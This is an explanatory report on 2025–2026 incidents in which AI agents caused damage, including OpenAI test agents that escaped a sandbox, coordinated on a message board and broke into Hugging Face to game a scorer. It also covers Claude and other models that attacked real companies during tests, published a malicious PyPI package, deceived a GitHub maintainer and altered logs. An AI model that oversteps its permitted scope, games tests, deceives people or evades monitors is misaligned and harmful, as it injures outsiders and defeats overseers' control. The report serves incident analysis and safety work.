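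The exposure lasted almost two hours, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and then closed the access. A spokesperson said nobody had mishandled user data. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that the company found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

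The agent had permission to post, and nothing made it wait for approval. It is less certain whether anyone had told it not to. The answer was meant only for the engineer who asked for it, but The Verge notes that it isn't clear whether the engineer had planned to post it anyway.

### User error or AI error

Amazon has argued most firmly that such events are not AI failures. It described the December interruption as "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company said that the cause was a role with the wrong permissions and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The Decoder also quotes Amazon as calling the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence" and saying it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. Gizmodo replied that although a person could have made the same error, an AI agent made this one.

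Amazon is right that the permission mattered, because a narrower role would have blocked the deletion whether a person or an agent requested it. But the agent may also have been a cause. The permission limits how much damage is possible, and the agent's behaviour determines how often that damage occurs. An engineer with excessive access will rarely delete a live environment to fix a routine problem. If agents do so more often, giving them the same role is riskier. Amazon's statement contains no figures that would let outsiders compare how often engineers and agents do this.

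Abdelwahab makes a similar point about Railway's API. He writes that a person running a command knows why, whereas an agent acts on an interpretation of its task that can drift, and it is often wrong about which systems are live. Railway had designed its API for scripts and engineers whose commands it could take at face value. This explains why a permission that had caused little trouble for years could become dangerous without anyone changing it.

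Calling an incident "user error" also assumes that the user could have chosen a safer setting. Lemkin could not, because Replit offered no setting that enforced a freeze. Crane could in principle have created a key with fewer permissions, but he says Railway gave no warning that the one he made could delete volumes. Another Railway customer was less sympathetic, writing in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a discussion started by sungkhum, that people who don't leave a production key in a random file should be fine. Yue had the most choice, because many email services let users give an application read-only access. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that people on X questioned why a safety specialist had taken the risk.

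In the Kiro case, the user was one of Amazon's own engineers, so calling the event user error moves the blame from an Amazon product to an Amazon employee, and the company remains responsible either way. Amazon also sells Kiro, and its leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use among staff, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon therefore has a commercial reason to protect Kiro's reputation, but its diagnosis of the access controls may still be correct.

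Meta's spokesperson responded much as Amazon had. She said that the agent had only answered a question, that a notice identified it as a bot, and that the engineer who followed its advice could have prevented the incident by checking that advice. Masad, in contrast, accepted that the deletion at Replit should never have been possible. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes that Crane, who had the strongest motive to blame the model, placed more blame on the surrounding systems.

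### Which fixes are barriers

The measures that the companies announced or described after these accidents differ in what they act on.

| Measure | Acts on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent consults company documentation | Instruction | The agent can still give false answers or run a harmful command |
| Replit separates the databases and makes the agent's view of live data read-only | Permission | A customer can publish faulty code that damages live data |
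| Replit adds a planning-only mode | Permission, if the harness blocks changes | The protection ends when the customer leaves the mode |
| Railway supplies written guides that teach agents how its platform works | Instruction | The agent can depart from the guide |
| Railway makes the scope of its keys clearer | Permission, if customers choose narrow keys | An agent can find an old, broad key |
| Railway delays every volume deletion by 48 hours | Neither; it makes the deletion reversible | Nobody notices in time |
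| Amazon requires peer review for production access | Permission | The reviewer approves without looking closely |

Better instructions still help. An agent with the right documentation might have told Lemkin about the rollback, and most of an agent's choices are too small to control with a permission setting. But instructions fail without warning, and they are most likely to fail on long tasks. The Australian study by Reid and colleagues lists losing track of a task over longer contexts among the known weaknesses of language models. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that software development should never rely on AI guardrails alone.

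Planning modes and confirmation questions can be weaker safeguards than they appear. Planning modes have become a common response to accidents like Lemkin's, according to Tessl, but they protect data only if the software enforces them. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which Cursor's agent deleted files after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". A Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in how the application enforced its planning mode. Confirmation questions have a similar weakness, because an agent that can send a deletion command can usually also answer "yes". Crane therefore wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to the owner.

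A barrier must also cover every route to the data. The agent at PocketOS bypassed Railway's safer routes by using a key it found on the user's computer. Railway now offers agents a connection with short-lived keys and a fixed set of tools, but another agent could do the same wherever such a key remains. Abdelwahab's claim that the new connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong. The 48-hour delay is more robust because it applies whichever route the command takes.

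Narrower permissions for the agent would have helped least in Meta's March accident, because an employee, not the agent, changed who could see the data, using their own access. An approval step could have kept the agent's answer off the forum, but the engineer might have read the advice, believed it and posted it anyway. The safeguard had to apply to the change in data access, for example a rule that a second person must approve anything that opens sensitive data to more staff.

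## How OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face

The agents at Replit, PocketOS and Amazon did their damage with access that people had left within their reach. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. This was a sandbox escape in the strict sense because the agents defeated a barrier. The test was internal, so OpenAI was the agents' developer, host and operator, while Hugging Face was an affected outsider.

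Most of the detail comes from two reports dated 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical account of the incident. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs the agents' conduct from their messages and transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

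### The test and the two models

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In a typical task, an agent must use a specified security flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string of text, called the *flag*. According to the instructions, an agent that used any other route would fail. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs such tests to learn how well the model can hack and which safeguards it will need.

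To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. It also ran the test agents without the system prompts used in its products and without the second model that reviews risky actions in those products. OpenAI therefore relied almost entirely on the sandbox to contain the agents.

OpenAI has since measured the effect of the missing safeguards. In preliminary experiments, agents running with the harness and system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, attacked out-of-scope systems less than 1% as often as agents running with its simpler research prompts. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the figure. If it is roughly right, the July test is a poor guide to how often customers' agents would attack such systems.

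About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that only a few OpenAI employees used. It was similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to persist at difficult tasks and to work with other agents. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers in a version with its safeguards on. OpenAI's first public statement, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), described the research model as "an even more capable pre-release model", but the August report says OpenAI never intended to release it.

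Each agent worked in its own container, with no direct connection to the internet. Many tasks require extra software, so OpenAI ran an internal server from which agents could download software packages. The server used Artifactory, a program made by JFrog. It could connect to the internet, which made it a possible way out of the sandbox. Large numbers of agents also shared it, so agents that were supposed to be isolated could find traces of one another there.

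### Warnings from May to early July

The first signs came during training. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access to open them. It tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed. On 12 May another agent, which was missing a different file, left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login, so they could do this without getting past any barrier.

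On 26 May agents used the server to reach the internet. At about the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and some instances of forbidden internet access. Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated run with limited web access found already public access keys belonging to six Hugging Face users. They used these keys to create a repository and a small relay program on Hugging Face's platform through other people's accounts. OpenAI has found no connection between this and the July attack, which came more than six weeks later.

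Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights on the package server on 26 June. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. OpenAI's responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the server, which went down late on 4 July.

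While restoring the service on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user and other evidence that agents had taken administrator control. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had rebuilt the server, blocked the known routes and reported the flaw to JFrog. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

This repair dealt with a compromised server but did not address the agents' ability to work together. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not then know about the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered. The responders to the June alert had already identified the board, but that information had not reached those leaders. The repair was also too narrow technically. Willison (2026) reports in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog later released an update whose notes list eight vulnerabilities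 credited to OpenAI. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### From the restart to the attack

The new runs launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which had large enough budgets to work for days. The earliest transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed begin at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, agents had opened a page on the public internet.

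Later on 8 July, agents set up a new message board on the rebuilt server. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 more or less readable messages in a compressed shorthand. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, named owners for shared projects and made rules for vetoing one another's plans. One agent with a large budget acted as a coordinator and issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

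On 9 July two agents independently gained full control of the machine beneath their sandbox, and one of them then bypassed the network controls. On 10 July another agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access keys in a public dataset and posted them to the board. At that point the agents had keys to the platform but no way into Hugging Face's internal systems.

At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, a file that an agent had uploaded caused one of Hugging Face's servers to reveal internal credentials. Within half an hour, the credentials were on the message board. At 16:07, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access in several of the company's server clusters.

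About 700 agents eventually took part. The share of agents on the board that took part rose from about 20% to more than 90% during the first day, after one agent showed that the initial method worked. Agents that found the board during the attack tended to join very quickly.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but don't know what it was. The remaining agents copied private source code early on 13 July, and Hugging Face shut them out later that day. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the last recorded action at 14:14 UTC.

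### The customer's workload on Modal

Modal is a cloud company that rents out computing power. A customer was using it to run an application for CyberGym, a hacking benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. According to a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, the customer had published an access point that let anyone on the internet use its sandboxes. OpenAI's agents found the access point on 9 July and took full control of the customer's container.

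The agents already had internet access through the package server, but the container could run programs and send requests that the server could not. They used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face, and on 12 July they connected it to Hugging Face's internal network with stolen credentials.

Modal has confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way", which matches OpenAI's report. The agents controlled one customer's container but did not break out of it into Modal's own systems. The failure was in the customer's application, which the customer had misconfigured to run without a login. The agents still had to exploit the application to take control of the container.

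Modal's isolation protected Modal and its other customers, but it was not designed to stop a captured container from sending traffic to another company. Modal could cut off the agents' access once it knew about the problem. Hugging Face, the company under attack, contacted Modal on 13 July to get the agents locked out.

### What the agents reached at Hugging Face

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, all used for processing datasets, and gained full control of at least one underlying machine. They collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging system, and they downloaded four private code repositories. One agent modified a private repository and opened a draft request to merge the change. The request was closed before the change could reach any live software.

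The agents accessed much less of the customers' own data. According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), they accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The only customer records they read were operational data about search queries. The company counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and found no tampering with its public models or published software.

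The agents' choice of datasets was probably narrow more because of what they were looking for than because Hugging Face's defences stopped them. With the same administrator-level access and working credentials, agents with a different aim could have taken or altered much more.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions online. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were cheating but conclude that most of them were searching Hugging Face for information about how the automatic scorer worked, rather than for solutions.

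Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the correct flag for any task, so they no longer had much need for answers. But after reading the published paper on the benchmark, they inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Many had tasks that seemed impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for a way to deceive this check. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn about the check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, so an agent could have submitted its flag and received full marks.

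Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When limited to one main motive per agent, it assigned the scorer to about 60% and the solutions or records to about 30%. The investigators did not check the classifications closely and say the two motives were often hard to separate, so the ranking is less certain than the finding that both were common.

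Another motive was helping other agents, which appeared in 21 of the 100 cases. In 25 cases, an agent was following an assignment or a division of labour. Some agents risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could benefit only the others. Neither report describes harming Hugging Face as a goal in itself.

These models write out their reasoning before they act, and in the transcripts many of the agents noted that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found none in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task.

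Some agents held back, but this was very rare. One identified the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's servers but kept using the stolen credentials. A third asked the board for consent before emailing the owner of a private dataset, and ethical objections stopped the plan. The record contains no sign that the agents believed OpenAI had approved the target, a misunderstanding that might have excused them. As in the accidents at Replit and Meta, a limit that existed only as an instruction did not stop the action.

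### How the two companies made the connection

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's monitoring system, which uses AI to sort through security signals, had detected the attack. The company could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible and had reported the incident to law enforcement, but it did not know which model was involved. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both guesses were wrong, because OpenAI had switched off its own model's safeguards.

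OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this contact under 16 July.) At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity linked to the package server. The activity came from a separate series of actions, in which test agents were taking over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

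While investigating on 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face, which had been separately investigating the same incident, replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the break-in and had found the address of OpenAI's package server during its investigation.

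OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July in a post that gave only preliminary findings. Fortune (2026) reported the following week that security researchers and executives were pressing the company to say more.

The event was an accident for OpenAI but an attack for Hugging Face. Schneier, a security expert, asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under American computer-crime law. He compared the case to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and was also an escaped experiment.

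### When each ability was lost and regained

OpenAI lost its ability to limit the agents' reach on 26 May, when they first used the package server to get onto the internet. Rebuilding the server briefly restored this ability, and on 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. By the first minutes of 8 July, OpenAI had lost it again. Its network controls could not reliably keep the agents away from other companies' systems until 20 July, when OpenAI blocked all outgoing connections from the affected research systems and cut the agents off from the package server. Hugging Face lost control over access to its own servers on 11 July and recovered it on 13 July.

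It is harder to say when OpenAI lost the ability to see what its agents were doing. It had most of the records all along, and its staff noticed parts of the problem in May, on 27 June and on 5 July. But it did not realise until 20 July that these parts were connected and that the activity had reached another company. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week earlier, but it couldn't identify the operator because it could not see the agents' instructions or reasoning. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked the requests, so it had to use an open-weight model.

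OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since deployed, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans. But when a tool raised the alert on 27 June, people decided to let the run continue. OpenAI has therefore also changed the rule for responders, who should now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

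The agents also tampered with some of the records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they reviewed, in which an agent had made the log show a command other than the one it ran. All the examples they noticed were small trials, and the agents' preparations for them remained visible. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is difficult to reconcile with the altered results Wijk and colleagues found, which were in transcripts OpenAI had given them.

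As far as the reports show, OpenAI always had the technical ability to stop a run. It chose not to do so on 27 June, and from 8 to 19 July it did not know it needed to. Its staff began ending the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 on 19 July, about five and a half hours after the alert, and by the next day they had blocked new ones. Shutting down the research model took longer because it existed in several versions. OpenAI reported on 23 July that all workloads using that family of models had ended, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the main model and those derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. Hugging Face could lock the agents out but could not end their runs, which took place on OpenAI's computers.

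Both companies could undo much of the technical damage. Hugging Face replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and closed the routes the agents had used. OpenAI began rebuilding its own compromised systems on 20 July. But private code and data had already left Hugging Face, and neither company could reverse that.

In an earlier recovery attempt, on 6 July, OpenAI had erased the server and the messages on the old board. But the research model had been in training while that board existed, and training had rewarded some of the unauthorised cooperation. Erasing the server could not remove this learned behaviour from the model's weights, and its agents built another board within three days. In late July, OpenAI also restricted access to the weights.

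## When an outside tester's environment is open to the internet

OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by defeating a barrier. Over the next two months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests built by a contractor, Irregular, which had left its test environment open to the internet by mistake. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, disclosed that agents it was testing had targeted real people from an environment it had opened on purpose. The press often called these events escapes too, although the environments were already open. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, wrote that Claude models "broke out" of a supposedly isolated environment, and CyberScoop's headline was *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*.

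In a *sandbox escape* like OpenAI's, an agent defeats a barrier meant to contain it. In a *misconfiguration*, an error leaves the intended barrier absent or open. When an operator deliberately allows internet access, going online is not a failure, but the agent can still take an *out-of-scope action* by using its access for something the operator did not approve.

The terms "escape", "misconfiguration" and "deliberately open test" describe how an agent reached outside systems, not how badly it behaved there, since an agent can break into a company without defeating a sandbox. The distinction matters mainly because each case needs a different remedy. After an escape, the operator needs a stronger barrier. After a misconfiguration, somebody has to check that the barrier exists. A deliberately open test needs narrower access and closer supervision.

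### Irregular's simulations

Irregular is a startup in Tel Aviv with about 45 employees that tests models for security risks before their release. According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, the company typically tells a model that it is in a safe environment, often without internet access, and should do whatever is necessary to reach its goal. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, and the model is then scored on the techniques it tries. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that a round of testing runs at least thousands of simulations, usually within two or three days.

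One simulation tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a medium-sized company's live database. Irregular invented a name for the company, but its background check missed a little-known website that already used the name. The environment also had unintended internet access. The instructions gave internal addresses for the target, and in most runs the agent kept to those addresses. In a few runs, usually after hundreds of steps, it found the real website and attacked it. Irregular says the site lacked several common protections, so most leading models could exploit it easily.

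### Four cases at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases on 30 July. In September Anthropic added a fourth, from January, which its first search had missed. All four happened in challenges that Irregular had built, in which the agent had to break into a fictional target to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's prompt falsely told the agent that it had no internet access and did not specify which systems were in scope. Like OpenAI in its July test, Anthropic had switched off its hacking filters.

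Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it took about 1,800 actions against its simulated target without success, then found the real company, which had almost the same name. The model downloaded user records, read private chats and deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5 found a document in its simulated environment about a software package that the fictional company's staff would install. No such package existed on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so the agent published a malicious one there under that name. PyPI removed it in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, which the agent used to access the firm's live database. Anthropic isn't sure whether the challenge's designers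 wanted the agent to publish a package, but they cannot have wanted it to use the real registry.

The test environment automatically shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine online, scanned roughly 9,000 addresses and broke into an unrelated company's system.

The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which made its own target unreachable by creating a conflict between two network addresses. It tried to abort the task, but an error in Anthropic's harness made the command fail. It tried to abort seven more times, and between attempts it gained administrator access to an outsider's machine, collected more credentials and read one person's private information.

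In at least three of these cases, the agent turned to outside systems after failing to reach or solve its intended target. These failures do not excuse the intrusions, but testers can treat them as a warning sign, because they can usually tell when a target machine has gone offline.

### OpenAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI disclosed its own Irregular case on 4 August. It said its model attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target, apparently through a basic security flaw, and found and used credentials to operate the site. Meta disclosed a case the next day. According to Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026), Meta said its model had exploited a flaw in an outside service after a configuration error gave the model internet access. Meta did not name the model, but The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the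 internal environment of the company it broke into.

Google's case became public in September. *Google Says Gemini Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Gemini had gained access to the systems of three real companies. Irregular had told all four developers about the breaches in late July, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

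Irregular treats the developers' disclosures as a single issue that came from one simulation and says there are no active problems. This matches OpenAI's description of a fictional name that belonged to a real website. It fits less well with Anthropic's account, in which the 30 July cases came from three different fictional scenarios and only one depended on a shared name. A common fault in the network settings could explain all of them, but that fault would have affected more than one simulation.

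Irregular also says that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. A low rate is less reassuring when a company runs thousands of simulations for each model, and The Record criticised Irregular for not giving the total number of incidents. On 7 August Irregular had declined to say whether any other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*), though according to Constantin it had already told Google by then.

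METR (2026), the nonprofit whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, said after an initial scan of its own tests that it had no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

### AISI's deliberately open test

AISI asked its agents to solve a challenge in a simulated network. It wanted to measure what models could do with the resources of a capable human attacker, so it gave the agents access to the open internet, which they also needed for downloading tools, and switched off the developers' hacking filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models and identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

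Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes researchers who tied the 19 actions to "a few connected behaviors". Most came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on the code-sharing platform GitHub. The agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless.

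The agent also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other companies' AI tools. It left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only a person's vigilance prevented harm.

AISI says that no agent escaped its sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes the event the same way. It is less clear how well the agents knew the scope. AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloads, because it assumed safety-trained models didn't need such instructions. "Out of scope" here therefore means outside what AISI had approved, which was narrower than what it had written down. In some runs, a faulty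 prompt also led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no permitted solution, but agents went out of scope in other runs even when they had the information they needed to solve it properly.

### What the models did when the target was real

| Model and test | Response to signs that the target was real | What ended the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version (Irregular) | Treated the outside systems as part of the exercise, though it had repeatedly tried to abort | The run used up its token budget |
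| Claude Opus 4.7 (Irregular) | Identified the company as real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued | The company's server stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Irregular) | Noted signs of the real internet, explained them away and continued | The session timed out |
| Anthropic's internal research model (Irregular) | Recognised a real company after breaking in, then stopped | The agent's own decision |
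| Gemini (Irregular) | Stopped in all three intrusions | The agent's own decision |
| Claude Mythos 5 (AISI) | Continued to target real people | AISI shut down the runs |

Gemini has the best record here, but stopping in all three of its intrusions doesn't show that it would reliably stop. A model with an even chance of stopping each time would have a one in eight chance of stopping all three times. Stopping after an intrusion also limits the damage but doesn't prevent it.

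A single good outcome can mislead. In July, Anthropic cited its research model's decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism about its newer models. It later replayed the run many times from the point where the model had recognised the real company, and the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, half of the replays would have stopped within about 120 actions. But the chances may not be independent, in which case a model that did not stop early might have continued indefinitely.

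Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 responded to different kinds of information. Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 record at the point just before the agent committed to publishing its package, so that the internet looked more clearly real. After the edit, the model reasoned that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in roughly 45%, about as often as before. Only a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet always stopped it from publishing the package by the original route.

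Opus 4.7 already described its target as real, so further evidence of this didn't change its behavior, but evidence that it lacked permission did. A notice on the company's system denying access cut the share of replays in which the agent engaged with the real site from about 69% to 23%, and most of that 23% involved only reading. An explicit prohibition in the prompt cut the share to zero.

A working way to quit might also have prevented two of Anthropic's four cases, even with the internet connection still open. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an offer to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, the model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up without any such offer.

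The evidence from AISI's test is less favourable to Mythos 5. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports that follow-up analyses appeared on 23 October. AISI found that the model often continued even after receiving information that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

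### Who was responsible and what changed

In Anthropic's cases, Anthropic was the developer and operator, and Irregular was the host. Each made errors that the other could not easily correct. Irregular left the connection open and chose a name that belonged to a real website. Anthropic told its models, without checking, that they had no internet access, set no limits on where they could search, and supplied the faulty abort command. Either company could have found the problem by examining the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, but neither was watching the runs as they happened.

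Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, told The Indian Express that the models made the situation worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. AzerNEWS's *Israeli cyber firm blamed for AI hacking breaches* reports on an investigation in which the publication Effort held Anthropic and Irregular entirely responsible. Holding the companies accountable is reasonable, since a model cannot compensate anybody, but this conclusion does not divide the responsibility between them. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a sensible rule for a developer that uses several contractors, because the developer can require the same precautions from all of them.

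AISI was both host and operator, so it had no contractor to share the blame with. It had chosen to allow internet access and to do without live monitoring. It concedes that it was too slow to revisit the decision about internet access as models became more capable.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and has since resumed them under new conditions, set out in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, a test environment must have no internet access, and the tester must verify this before every evaluation. The tester should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each challenge has a solution. During a run, a monitor given the exercise's scope must alert a person and end the exercise if the agent goes beyond that scope.

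The prompt must also state what is in scope and express limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet." That instruction still applies if somebody has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" would then be false and would give the model a reason to treat everything it finds online as simulated. An instruction does not block access, so Anthropic asks for a barrier as well.

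Irregular disabled the simulation with the shared name and reviewed its logs. It is expanding manual review and has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to agree the details of each test with its customers in writing and to check fictional names again before each run, since someone could register a matching website at any time. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access. It is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that its challenges are solvable.

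Irregular still argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. Anthropic allows exceptions too, so the two differ less than their public positions suggest. Monitoring is the harder problem, because a log from a hacking test is full of attacks that the operator wants, and an ordinary security monitor will flag most of them. A monitor needs an accurate list of permitted targets to recognise the few attacks that are out of scope, and Anthropic's prompts had not contained one.

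### An open connection behind a login

Mythos 5's route to PyPI is hard to classify as either an escape or a misconfiguration. Opus 4.7's environment was connected directly to the internet, but Mythos 5 got online by using credentials it had found during the task. If a login counts as a barrier, as it ordinarily does, then Mythos 5 got past one, and the press was right to call this case an escape.

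This case is a misconfiguration. The login was for one of the simulated machines that the agent was assigned to break into, and using credentials it found there was a normal part of that work. The tester had intended to keep the agent off the internet by leaving those machines unconnected, but they were connected. The case would have been an escape if the credentials had belonged to a gateway that Irregular had set up to control traffic leaving the simulation.

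The same test applies to AISI's agent, which used the anonymity network Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. GitHub had built those restrictions to protect its own service, and AISI was not relying on them to contain the agent. Getting around them was therefore an out-of-scope action, regardless of the skill it required.

The Mythos 5 case was classified as a misconfiguration, but that kind of fault can be hard to find. Anthropic's research model also reached the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack. A tester who checked only the agent's own machine could have found no open connection and declared the environment sealed. The check has to include every machine the agent might take over.

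## Is the model or the platform the cause?

People have explained accidents like those at Hugging Face and Irregular in two ways. One is that the model pursued its task beyond the limits its operator had set. This is an *alignment failure*, meaning that the model's behaviour didn't match what the people responsible for it wanted, and it calls for better training. The other is that somebody left the agent with access to too much, which is a *security failure* and calls for better barriers.

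Access alone cannot explain why agents in the same position behaved differently. In July, a few of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, although they could read the same message board as the hundreds that joined. *Deviant Machines* (2026) quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

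The security explanation starts from the fact that an agent can't damage what it can't reach, whatever it is trying to do. Keeper Security, which sells software for managing access, argues in Global Security Mag that alignment tests show how a model should behave but not what it can technically reach. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but it is right. A closed network confines both a badly trained model and a well-trained one that has misunderstood its task.

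Developers tend to accept both explanations. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face break-in was a failure of alignment as much as of security. In Anthropic's cases, the models didn't need an unknown software flaw to get online. Yet Anthropic also named two alignment problems, which *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) lists as motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow goal. Both explanations are probably right, but a company still wouldn't know how much each factor contributed or which to fix first.

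### A model of repeated attempts

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) offers a way to do this arithmetic. It treats an agent's run as a series of attempts, up to a limit $K$ called the retry budget. An attempt may be a tool call or a turn, as long as the researcher fixes the unit in advance. An attempt ends the run if the agent completes the task within scope, stops safely (by declaring the task impossible or asking a person for help), or produces an out-of-scope effect. Otherwise the agent continues, even if a barrier has just blocked it.

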